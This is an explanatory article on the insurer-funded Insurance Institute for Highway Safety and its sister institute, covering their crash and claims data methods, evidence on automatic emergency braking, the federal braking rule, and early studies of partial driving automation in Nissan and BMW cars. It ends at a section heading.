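# The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, insurer-funded crash research and the case for automated driving

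## The institute, its funders and its two kinds of data

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit that crash-tests cars and studies what causes crashes, how to prevent them and how to make them survivable. Its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), analyzes car insurance claims. Car insurers fund both. The institutes built their reputation on seat belts, airbags and crash-test ratings, but they now also study driving automation, from automatic braking to driverless taxis. Manufacturers, legislators and safety campaigners cite the results both for and against automated driving. How strongly the figures support either position depends on who collects them, which records they use and which cars the researchers compare.

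### Founders, funders and budget

Three trade associations, backed by more than 500 car insurers, founded IIHS in 1959. Together they represented 80% of the American car insurance market, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. For its first decade, the institute funded road safety work at universities and other organizations. Its board then voted to turn it into a research organization, and in 1969 William Haddon Jr., a physician who had been the first federal highway safety chief, became its president. Until then, road safety work had aimed almost entirely at preventing crashes. Haddon wanted researchers to look at every point where they could reduce the harm, including the car's structure and roadside objects.

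HLDI followed in 1972. One of its earliest findings was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, though many people had supposed that small cars would avoid crashes because they were nimble. HLDI needed insurers' records of what they had paid to establish this, since no crash test could have shown it.

IIHS's *Member groups* describes both institutes as "wholly supported" by insurers and two of their trade associations. The insurers it lists include State Farm, GEICO, Progressive and Allstate as well as small state farm bureaus. More than 100 companies belong, and they write 94% of the liability premiums for private cars in the United States. According to IIHS's *Membership*, each company pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its liability premiums, so every new member lowers the cost for the rest. The money goes into a common fund rather than to particular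 studies, which removes one common way for funders to influence research, though insurers as a group still share an interest in fewer and cheaper claims. IIHS states that it does not lobby.

IIHS and HLDI are, for most purposes, one organization with two kinds of data. IIHS took in about $34.4 million in 2024, spent almost exactly the same amount, and had a staff of 101. HLDI is much smaller. ProPublica's *Highway Loss Data Institute*, a digest of its tax returns, lists revenue of $5.2 million and expenses of $4.8 million for the same year. Adding the two budgets together would double-count money, because IIHS funds HLDI. In IIHS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the entry for HLDI is $4,297,917, exactly the amount HLDI reported as program revenue that year. The two also share their senior officers. David Harkey is president of both and works 36 hours a week for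 IIHS and nine for HLDI, according to the 2024 return that appears in Siviq's *Highway Loss Data Institute*.

The 2020 return also shows that the institute spent $11.0 million on the Vehicle Research Center, its test site in Virginia, and $4.4 million on communications, more than the $3.7 million it spent on research into drivers and roads. That is a lot of publicity for a research body, but IIHS can only test, publish and recommend, so it relies on publicity to have any influence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can make rules. Manufacturers must comply with its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and certify that they do, and companies testing automated cars on public roads must report crashes to it.

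It has nevertheless strongly influenced how manufacturers design cars. In 1995 the institute began rating cars on a frontal crash test in which only part of the car's front strikes the barrier. About half of the first vehicles were rated marginal or poor; since the 2013 model year virtually all have earned the top rating, "good". Whenever most cars pass, IIHS introduces a harder test. The best performers receive an award, Top Safety Pick or Top Safety Pick+, which carmakers can advertise. Buyers consult the ratings, so manufacturers design with the tests in mind. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, describe the aim as design improvements beyond what federal standards require. This is the institute's own account of its influence, and federal rules and engineering were advancing over the same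 years. Still, ratings rose from poor to good after one new test after another, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In 2013 IIHS extended its ratings to crash avoidance and began to rate automatic brakes.

Insurers elsewhere pay for similar work. RCAR, formerly the Research Council for Automobile Repairs, is an international network of insurer-funded research centers. It was founded in 1972 and had 22 members in 18 countries in January 2025, including Thatcham in Britain and Allianz's center in Germany. IIHS joined in 1997. The network works mainly on repair engineering. Insurers took up vehicle research partly because of the cost of repairing bumpers.

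### Features that step in and systems that drive

Arguments about "self-driving" cars often lump together technologies that have little in common. The usual way to separate them is a scale from SAE International, an engineers' standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how they divide the driving tasks between the human and the system while a feature is on.

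| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Drives and does the rest | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times | Nissan's ProPILOT Assist on a highway |
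| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on approved roads |
| 4 | Drives within set places and conditions | Rides as a passenger | A Waymo driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives anywhere, in all conditions | Rides as a passenger | None in service |

The important difference between Levels 2 and 3 is who is driving. At Level 2 and below, the person is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", in the words of the SAE chart reproduced in the Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*. At Level 3 and above, the system is driving whenever it is on.

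The SAE document assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same Nissan may be at Level 2 on the freeway and at Level 0 ten minutes later on a side street. The level describes the role that the designers intended, whatever happens in practice. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. A higher level therefore means that the machine does more, but not that the car is safer, which has to be measured.

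Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision ahead, does not fit neatly into the scheme. SAE excludes it from driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving. NHTSA puts such features at Level 0, under the name "momentary driver assistance". The difference is only in labeling, and both treat AEB as a crash-avoidance feature that acts only when a crash is near.

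The distinction matters for measuring safety because drivers mostly leave crash-avoidance features on, whereas partial automation (Level 2) works only when they turn it on. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a presentation by HLDI's head of insurance operations, reported that researchers who checked cars at dealerships in 2018 and 2024 found front crash prevention switched on in an average of 93% of them both times, so a car that has AEB is nearly always using it. Most drivers use partial automation only occasionally (IIHS, 2024). A study of cars with and without Level 2 systems therefore compares two groups that people mostly drive by hand, and even a large effect on the automated miles could shrink to almost nothing in the total.

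### What police reports contain

IIHS relies mainly on police records of crashes. Jessica Cicchino, its senior vice president for research, gives the fullest description of how it turns these records into a crash rate. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police files from 17 states, covering 2013 to 2022, to study Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation.

Each state codes its crashes in its own way, so the researchers must first convert the files to a common format. Every car has a unique serial number, the vehicle identification number (VIN). Cicchino obtained lists from the manufacturers of which VINs had which features and matched them to the cars in the crash files. The files also describe the circumstances of each crash. To identify rear-end crashes that a study car had caused, she selected those in which its front had hit the back of another vehicle, and excluded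 cars that were reversing. To find the type of road, she placed the crash's coordinates on a federal road map and accepted a match within 18 meters.

That gives a count of crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven, which the police files don't provide. HLDI bought odometer readings from CARFAX, which collects them from inspections, services and sales, and divided the miles between two readings by the days between them to get a daily average. Cicchino multiplied that average by the number of days for which HLDI's member companies had insured such cars, so even the police-based study relies on insurers' records to estimate mileage.

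Police data cover serious crashes well but miss many minor ones. Two drivers who scrape bumpers in a parking lot often swap details and leave, and states differ in how much damage a crash must cause before someone has to report it. Cicchino also could not tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash, only that the car had it.

### What insurance claims contain

Insurers with about 85% of the American market for private car insurance send HLDI their policy and claims records. For each car, these give the VIN, how long the cover ran, the limits and deductibles, where the owner keeps the car, and the age and sex of the "rated driver", the person on whom the insurer based the price. HLDI uses the VIN to identify the model and its equipment, and can then compare claims for cars with and without a feature. The data set is very large and includes dented doors and cracked bumpers that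 police never saw, but it too omits small repairs that drivers pay for themselves.

An American car policy bundles several kinds of cover, and HLDI analyzes six of them separately. Three matter most here. Suppose that a driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a light:

- the repair of the driver's own car is a **collision** claim;
- the repair of the car in front is a **property damage liability** claim, because the driver caused damage to someone else's property;
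- treatment for the other motorist's neck is a **bodily injury liability** claim, because the driver caused someone else's injury.

The remaining three are medical payments and personal injury protection, which mostly cover people in the insured car, and comprehensive, which covers theft and damage from causes other than a crash. A safety feature's measured effect can depend on which coverage is studied. The effect of a brake that prevents rear-end crashes should be clearest in property damage liability claims, since those come from running into other people's cars. It is harder to see in collision claims, which also arise when a driver slides into a ditch or hits a pole.

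Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for one year. Claim severity is the average payment per claim. Their product is the overall loss, which the insurer has to recover in premiums. Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, 1,000 cars produce 60 claims in a year, averaging $5,000 and totaling $300,000. Fitting the cars with a brake that prevents 20 small bumps costing $1,000 each would cut frequency by a third but raise the average claim to $7,000, because the cheap claims would be gone. The total would fall by only 7%. HLDI sorts claims by size because of this problem. For property damage, Moore separates claims under $1,500, those from $1,500 to $6,999, and those of $7,000 or more.

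HLDI's researchers can sometimes tell from a repair estimate which side of a car was hit, and Moore puts front-to-rear crashes at 41% of estimates. But the claims data do not include the type of road or whether an automated system was on. This is a limited problem for studying AEB, which is always on and useful on most roads. It is a serious problem for studying a system that people use on freeways, because the many minor low-speed crashes elsewhere will obscure any effect the system has.

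A year of insurance is also a crude measure of exposure, the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. Suppose a commuter drives 20,000 miles a year and makes a claim once in ten years, while a retired driver covers 5,000 miles a year and makes a claim once in twenty. The commuter makes twice as many claims per insured year but half as many per mile, with one in 200,000 miles against one in 100,000. Miles are the better denominator for most questions about automation, but the risk per mile depends on the road. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A group of cars driven mostly on interstates will therefore have a low crash rate per mile with or without automation.

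### Comparing two groups of cars

Most of the findings about automated driving come down to one number, the rate ratio:

rate ratio = (crashes of equipped cars ÷ their miles) ÷ (crashes of unequipped cars ÷ their miles)

Suppose cars with a new feature have 60 crashes in 40 million miles, or 1.5 per million, and cars without it have 100 in 50 million, or 2.0 per million. The ratio of the rates is 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.75, so the equipped cars crash 25% less often. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

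Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. With so few crashes, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none. With ten times as many crashes and miles, the interval would narrow to about 0.68 to 0.83 and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, which is why the volume of HLDI's data is useful.

More data does not solve a second problem, which is that people choose their cars. Suppose the feature prevents no crashes, but cautious drivers are more likely to buy it. If cautious drivers crash once per million miles whatever they drive, and other drivers crash three times, cars with the feature will still have a lower crash rate.

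| | Cautious drivers | Other drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped cars | 30 crashes in 30 million miles | 30 crashes in 10 million miles | 60 crashes in 40 million miles |
| Unequipped cars | 25 crashes in 25 million miles | 75 crashes in 25 million miles | 100 crashes in 50 million miles |

The totals and the ratio of 0.75 are the same as in the first example, but within each group of drivers the ratio is 1. The apparent benefit comes entirely from who bought the cars. Collecting a hundred times as much data would not correct the error and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

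Researchers adjust for this as far as their records allow. Cicchino used a regression, a statistical model that in effect compares similar cases, to account for the state, the driver's age and sex, and the model year. But no insurer's file includes a driver's level of caution or the length of their commute, and the age and sex on a policy may not be those of the person driving. The cars differ too, because manufacturers sell features in packages. A car with partial automation may also have better headlights or a more capable automatic brake.

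HLDI also has to judge which cars to use for comparison. When it examined claims for the 2019 Tesla Model 3, it used four control groups. It began with all midsize luxury four-door cars of that year, then kept only those priced between $35,000 and $60,000, then only those with standard AEB, and finally only those not available with steering assistance. Each step removes one rival explanation for a difference in claims but leaves fewer cars to compare. None of the steps can remove the differences between people who buy Teslas and people who buy other cars.

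## Automatic emergency braking: measured benefits, ratings and a federal rule

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is easier to study with these methods than most driving technology. Drivers seldom switch it off, and carmakers sold it as an option for years, so researchers could compare cars of the same model with and without it. This evidence is probably the strongest that the insurers' institutes have on any automated feature. It underlies both a voluntary commitment by carmakers and a federal rule that carmakers have challenged in court.

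### How the brake works

An AEB system uses a camera, a radar or both to estimate how far away an obstacle is and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car traveling at 25 mph toward a stationary car 22 meters ahead will hit it in about two seconds. As the time runs down, most systems first flash or sound an alert, known as forward collision warning. If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, the system adds braking force, as NHTSA explained when it proposed a federal rule in 2023.

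Automatic braking is much harder at high speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 8 meters to stop from 25 mph and 48 meters from 62 mph. To avoid a collision, it must start braking 0.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle at 25 mph, and 1.7 seconds before at 62 mph. In that extra second, the obstacle might have moved or the driver might have steered around it. A system that acts early will therefore sometimes brake hard unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind. Engineers call this a false positive, and it is central to the dispute over the federal rule.

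Braking too late to prevent a crash still makes it less severe. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph removes 64% of the car's kinetic energy.

### Rear-end crashes

Cicchino published the first American estimate from police records in January 2016. She compared rear-end crash rates in 22 states from 2010 to 2014 for Acura, Honda, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo cars with optional crash prevention and the same models without it. She counted only crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle in front. Cars with both warning and automatic braking had 39% fewer of these crashes, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016).

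She then added cars from Fiat Chrysler and another year of crashes from some states, and the estimate rose to 50%. One more manufacturer and a little more data had moved it by 11 points, so the famous "half" is an average over particular brakes on particular cars. The final figures are those of Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*:

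| System | Hitting the vehicle in front | The same, with injuries | Being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed AEB without warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning and AEB | −50% | −56% | +20% |

Cars with warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often (last column), probably because a car that stops suddenly gives the driver behind less time to react. If a group of cars without these systems hits others 100 times and is hit 100 times, then on Cicchino's percentages the same cars with both systems would hit others 50 times and be hit 120 times, so their total rear-end crashes would fall by only 15%. The increase in being hit should shrink as the cars behind get AEB too. IIHS research from September 2025 provides some support for this. According to CollisionWeek, AEB reduced the rear-end crashes that result when drivers brake sharply at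 intersections with red-light cameras to avoid a fine.

Automatic braking may not account for the whole reduction, since nearly all the equipped cars also had adaptive cruise control. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy the system, a possibility Cicchino could partly check. Volvo's low-speed system, City Safety, was standard on two models, so nobody had chosen it as an option, and those cars still had 43% fewer striking crashes than comparable luxury models. Volvo drivers may differ from other luxury-car drivers, but the two study designs have different flaws and gave similar results, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to careful buyers.

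Results from fast roads suggest that the drivers accounted for some of the reduction. City Safety worked only at speeds up to 19 mph, yet in the first version of the study the Volvos had 25% fewer striking crashes on roads with limits of 50 mph or more. Cicchino pointed out that traffic on fast roads is sometimes very slow too, but that may not explain so large a reduction.

*Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* covered pickup trucks, which the first IIHS study left out, in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. IIHS put the reduction at 43%, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. One of the paper's two methods, quasi-induced exposure, needs no mileage data. The researchers compared how often trucks hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. They assumed that being hit depends on time spent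 in traffic and not on the truck's own brakes, but the 2017 results cast doubt on that assumption. If AEB makes a vehicle 20% more likely to be hit, a true reduction of 50% will look like 58%. The paper's other method, crash rates per registered vehicle, does not have this problem.

Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, sorted more than 160,000 rear-end crashes by whether the vehicle in front was a car, a truck or a motorcycle. They argued that testing with trucks and motorcycles could push manufacturers to improve how their systems perform in those crashes.

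The newest insurer-funded estimate is based on insurance claims and appears to show a much smaller benefit. In March 2026 HLDI published an analysis of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, sold with six different bundles of driver assistance. With the most basic bundle, AEB and forward collision warning, property damage liability claims fell by 13% and bodily injury liability claims by 9%, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Cicchino's 50% covers only the crashes that AEB is meant to prevent, whereas HLDI's 13% covers all property damage liability claims, including those for cars scraped while parking. If front-to-rear crashes make up about 41% of these claims, as they do of Moore's repair estimates, and AEB affects no other claims, a 13% fall overall means a fall of roughly a third in those crashes, which is still below 50% but much closer to the police figures.

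Claims fell by up to 39% with the larger Mazda bundles, though the average claim cost more, partly because sensors are expensive to replace. Moore described the drop in claims as "compounding crash reductions" in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). The larger bundles also tended to contain newer versions of the same systems, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from adding features and how much from improving the automatic braking.

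### Pedestrians and the dark

Pedestrians are harder to detect than cars. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) again compared vehicles with and without the optional system. She measured pedestrian crashes per insured year and also relative to a type of crash that the system could not affect. Equipped vehicles had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning.

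These exceptions matter because many pedestrians die in those conditions. In a petition to NHTSA that March, IIHS (2022) reported that pedestrian AEB reduced crash risk by 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark with some lighting, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. Crashes in unlit darkness made up 14% of all pedestrian crashes in 2020 but about 36% of the fatal ones, so a system can prevent a quarter of pedestrian crashes but a considerably smaller share of the deaths. IIHS and HLDI asked the agency to require AEB that could detect and avoid pedestrians in the dark.

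Cicchino's result alone does not prove that the brakes were useless at night, because a modest benefit can go undetected in a subgroup with few crashes. But many vehicles also performed poorly in nighttime track tests. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that when IIHS introduced a night test in August 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

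Manufacturers have improved the systems since. In night tests by AAA, the federation of American motoring clubs, cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in none of the trials in 2019 and in 60% in 2025, the AASHTO Journal reported. When AAA dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear, some cars did better, but others failed to detect it at all.

### What carmakers and the government found

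All the crash and claims estimates cited so far come from insurer-funded institutes. The main alternative is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which eight carmakers and the US Department of Transportation formed in 2018. The carmakers supply data on each vehicle's equipment, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, matches the data to police crash reports. The partnership's first effectiveness study, in 2022, used reports from 13 states. The second, in January 2025, covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes it as the largest to date. A third, in November 2025, looked at injury crashes.

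| Reduction in | Insurers' institutes | Carmakers, NHTSA and MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 50% (2017) | 49% (2022); 46% for 2015–17 models, 52% for 2021–23 models (2025) |
| Rear-end crashes with injuries | 56% (2017) | 53% (2022); up to 60% (2025) |
| Pedestrian crashes | 25–27% (2022) | 9%, including cyclists and others (2025) |
| All property damage liability claims | 13%, Mazda's basic bundle (2026) | Not measured |

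Estimates of how much automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes appear to differ very little by sponsor. This agreement makes it unlikely that one sponsor distorted the result, but both sets of studies could still share an error, because they are less independent than they look. Both rely on police reports and on manufacturers' information about equipment, and neither assigned the brakes to vehicles at random. Insurers wanted fewer claims, carmakers were selling the feature and NHTSA was promoting it, so none of the sponsors had much reason to hope for a low estimate.

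The pedestrian estimates differ by a factor of nearly three. Part of the gap may come from definitions. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* bases its 9% on single-vehicle frontal crashes with anyone not in a motor vehicle, including cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. The studies also cover different vehicles and years. Sponsorship is a poor explanation, because the partners' interests conflicted. NHTSA had just issued a rule on pedestrian braking and stood to gain from a high figure, while the carmakers' trade association was suing to overturn that rule. Until someone reconciles the two estimates, 27% is best treated as the upper end of a wide range.

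The 50% and 13% figures come from two institutes with the same funders and the same president, so the difference between the figures is due more to what the researchers counted than to who paid them.

### Ratings and the 2016 commitment

IIHS began pressing manufacturers before these results were available. In its first AEB test, a car drove toward a single stationary target at 12 and 25 mph. IIHS dropped the test in 2022, after nearly every vehicle had earned the top rating, and replaced it in 2024 with runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph. The new targets include a motorcycle and a semitrailer, sometimes off-center in the lane, according to AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025). By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles tested had earned good or acceptable ratings, Claims Journal's *IIHS Test Shows Automakers Making Strides on Front Crash Prevention*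 (2025) reports. The Audi Q7 and Nissan Altima were among those that did poorly.

Ratings reward the best cars but do not require carmakers to install AEB. IIHS and NHTSA therefore brokered a voluntary commitment in 2016. Twenty carmakers promised to put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles with a gross weight (the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded) of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023. They promised to do the same for 95% of all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds by 2026, which added heavy pickups and large vans.

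By 2019 Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla had met the first target. Ten companies had met it a year later, but five of the 20 still fitted automatic emergency braking to fewer than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, went from 43% of its vehicles in 2021 to more than 95% a year later. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche made their big increases in the final year, and by December 2023 all 20 companies had met the target.

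Stellantis completed the second stage in 2026 by equipping every vehicle it built in the heavier class over the year to August 31. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), published on December 2, presents this as a success for cooperation between industry and safety advocates, but also shows how little the carmakers had promised. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of the two old tests, or by 5 mph in both. So a car that hit the target at 20 mph instead of 25, and at 7 mph instead of 12, would pass. The 95% also applied to each company's whole range, so a company that sold many cars could leave much of its heavier class without AEB.

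General Motors met the commitment, yet its Chevrolet Express 2500 and GMC Savana 2500 vans still had no AEB in October 2026, only an optional warning. Both were among the 11 models in the first group of work vehicles that IIHS (2026) tested for crash avoidance. Seven of the 11 earned a poor rating for avoiding other vehicles. Some of the tall pickups had more trouble avoiding a child in daylight than an adult at night. Their sensors sit near the rearview mirror, so a child detected at a distance could disappear from view as the truck got closer.

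### The federal rule and the carmakers' challenge

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance. NHTSA responded in May 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which it estimated would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
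|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95% of each company's, up to 10,000 pounds | All new cars and light trucks, up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one low-speed test, or by 5 mph in two | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph; brake for an imminent crash at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness; brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | 2023 and 2026, both met | September 2029 for most carmakers; NHTSA proposes 2031 |
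| If a company fails | Bad publicity | Breach of federal law |

The insurers' institutes got their main request from 2022, a requirement that covers darkness. Carmakers objected to most of the rest. In June 2024, several manufacturers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. That November the agency clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected the other requests. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that John Bozzella, the association's president, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, make vehicles more expensive and do little for safety.

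The complaint about frustrated drivers has some technical basis, because a car that must avoid all contact at 62 mph has to brake early, and early braking brings more false positives. The evidence for the rule is also weakest here. Both IIHS and PARTS studied brakes that carmakers had tuned as they chose, with no requirement that the cars stop completely at such speeds. Their findings show that AEB works, but not how much more a stricter version would achieve or how often it would brake unnecessarily.

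On January 17, 2025, the association asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Three days later the incoming Trump administration froze pending regulations, and in February the court put the case on hold at the Department of Transportation's request. The case was still on hold in April 2026. Meanwhile, NHTSA had delayed adding pedestrian AEB and other features to its own five-star ratings after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, 2025).

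On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most carmakers until September 2031 to comply and small manufacturers until September 2032. The extension is only a proposal, although NHTSA announced it as done in the headline *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is formally published, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency's main reason for the extension is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. It is also asking for data on false positives and the dangers of unexpected braking.

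Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that carmakers already had more than five years to comply. The group is an alliance of insurance companies and consumer, medical and police organizations. By contrast, the IIHS article of December 2 mentions the proposed extension without criticizing it, and quotes IIHS president Harkey crediting carmakers for acting before the federal requirements begin.

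### Was the voluntary route faster?

The commitment appears to have spread AEB much sooner than the federal rule will. All 20 companies had met the commitment's first target before the rule was final, and the rule will bind nobody until 2029 at the earliest. Four companies had finished by 2019, which suggests that some would have fitted AEB anyway. But Stellantis more than doubled the share of its vehicles with AEB in the year before a deadline, probably in response to it.

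The comparison is unfair to regulation, however, because the rule started later than the commitment. The rule will take about eight years from the act of Congress to the current deadline. A rule begun in 2016 and moving at the same pace would have taken effect in 2024, a year after the commitment's first target. Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, did petition the agency in 2016 for a rule requiring AEB. Given the technology of the time, such a rule would have been much weaker than FMVSS 127, but it would have applied to every van.

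A better argument for the voluntary route is that automatic braking kept improving without a rule in force. The PARTS estimate of the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% for the oldest models to 52% for the newest, and night-time performance improved in AAA's tests. The commitment can't have caused this, since a system that barely slowed the car satisfied it. Competition and the harder IIHS tests are more plausible causes. If so, the improvement depends on someone testing the vehicle and on buyers caring about the result. Work vans had neither until 2026, and they have the worst automatic braking or none at all.

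The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest for vehicles that ordinary buyers don't compare, and for fast roads and unlit streets, where the commitment required nothing. Even FMVSS 127 doesn't cover the heaviest pickups in the IIHS tests, which exceed its 10,000-pound limit.

### Why a good brake does not make a good driver

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also accused the Department of Transportation of inconsistency for speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which use automatic braking, while delaying the AEB requirement. This is a reasonable criticism of the department's priorities, but it would be a mistake to treat AEB's record as evidence for automated driving.

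In every study above, people drove both the equipped and the unequipped cars. The researchers measured what happens when a machine assists for a second or two after the driver has failed to react. They did not measure how well a machine would handle the hours of driving in between, when a person chooses the speed, gives way and notices a child between parked cars.

AEB and driverless cars also have to meet different standards. If AEB misses an obstacle, the driver may still brake, and the car is no worse off than one without the system. AEB that prevents only half of the rear-end crashes drivers would otherwise cause is therefore an excellent safety feature. A driverless car has no driver to brake for it, so every obstacle it misses is a potential crash, including obstacles a human would have avoided without thinking. Even with the best emergency brake on the market, it could be more dangerous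 than an ordinary driver if it created more emergencies. The only way to find out whether it is more dangerous is to count its crashes across all its driving. Partial automation has to be judged the same way, and Cicchino's study of Nissan and BMW cars found no convincing benefit from it beyond that of the crash-avoidance features.

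## Partial automation: crash studies of Nissan and BMW cars and ratings of safeguards

Partial automation (Level 2) combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. More than half of the model lines on sale in the United States in 2023 offered it, under names such as Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot. IIHS and HLDI have looked for a safety benefit in insurance claims and police records, and since 2024 IIHS has rated how well these systems keep drivers watching the road.

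### What partial automation could add

There are good reasons to expect some benefit. In research that Cicchino reviews, drivers who use ACC leave longer gaps, tailgate less and change lanes less often. Lane centering should keep a car from drifting, whereas lane departure prevention, the equivalent crash-avoidance feature, corrects the steering only once the car has begun to leave its lane.

Most cars with partial automation already have crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). If AEB prevents half of rear-end crashes, partial automation can help only with the other half, and these are the difficult ones, such as crashes at high speed or into motorcycles and trucks. Partial automation relies on similar sensors, so it may miss the same things.

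The share of crashes that partial automation could prevent is also small. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, even a perfect system would prevent about 3% of all crashes. The limit is higher for systems that people also use on other roads.

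### HLDI's claims studies

HLDI published studies of both makes in 2021. *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* has the larger set of results and covers about 8 million insured vehicle years of BMWs and Minis. BMW sold its features in packages, each adding to the one before, and told HLDI which cars had which package. The table compares each package with cars that had none of these features, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

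| Package | Property damage liability claims | Bodily injury liability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane departure warnings | +2.7% (−4.7 to +10.7) | +6.9% (−12.4 to +30.4) |
| Warnings and AEB | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −18.9% (−26.3 to −10.8) |
| Warnings, AEB and ACC | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −25.9% (−48.8 to +7.1) |
| All of these, lane steering and front cross-traffic alert | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) | −31.0% (−39.9 to −20.7) |

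The reduction in property damage claims almost doubles, rising by 12 percentage points, in BMWs with adaptive cruise control (ACC). Adding lane steering, which completes the partial automation, barely changes it. The increase with ACC may have come from the brakes, because Cicchino later discovered that BMW had fitted a better automatic brake to the cars with ACC. On some models the basic brake worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at all speeds.

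The apparent lack of benefit from lane steering is also uncertain, because cars with ACC but no lane steering made up less than 1% of the insured years and their interval is therefore wide. A rough calculation that treats the last two rows as independent gives a range of about 15% either way for the effect of adding lane steering on property damage claims.

HLDI's Nissan study covered Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. IIHS reports that property damage liability claims were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and AEB, and that neither ACC nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further. Collision claims changed little with any of the features.

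A larger problem for both studies was that claims from other roads could hide an effect on freeways. Suppose that partial automation prevents 20% of crashes on freeways and that freeways produce 10% of claims. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 would come from freeways and the system would prevent 20 of those, reducing the total by only 2%. If drivers used the system for half of their freeway miles, the reduction would be 1%. The interval for BMW's fullest package is almost eight percentage points wide, so HLDI could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit on freeways.

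### Cicchino's crash study

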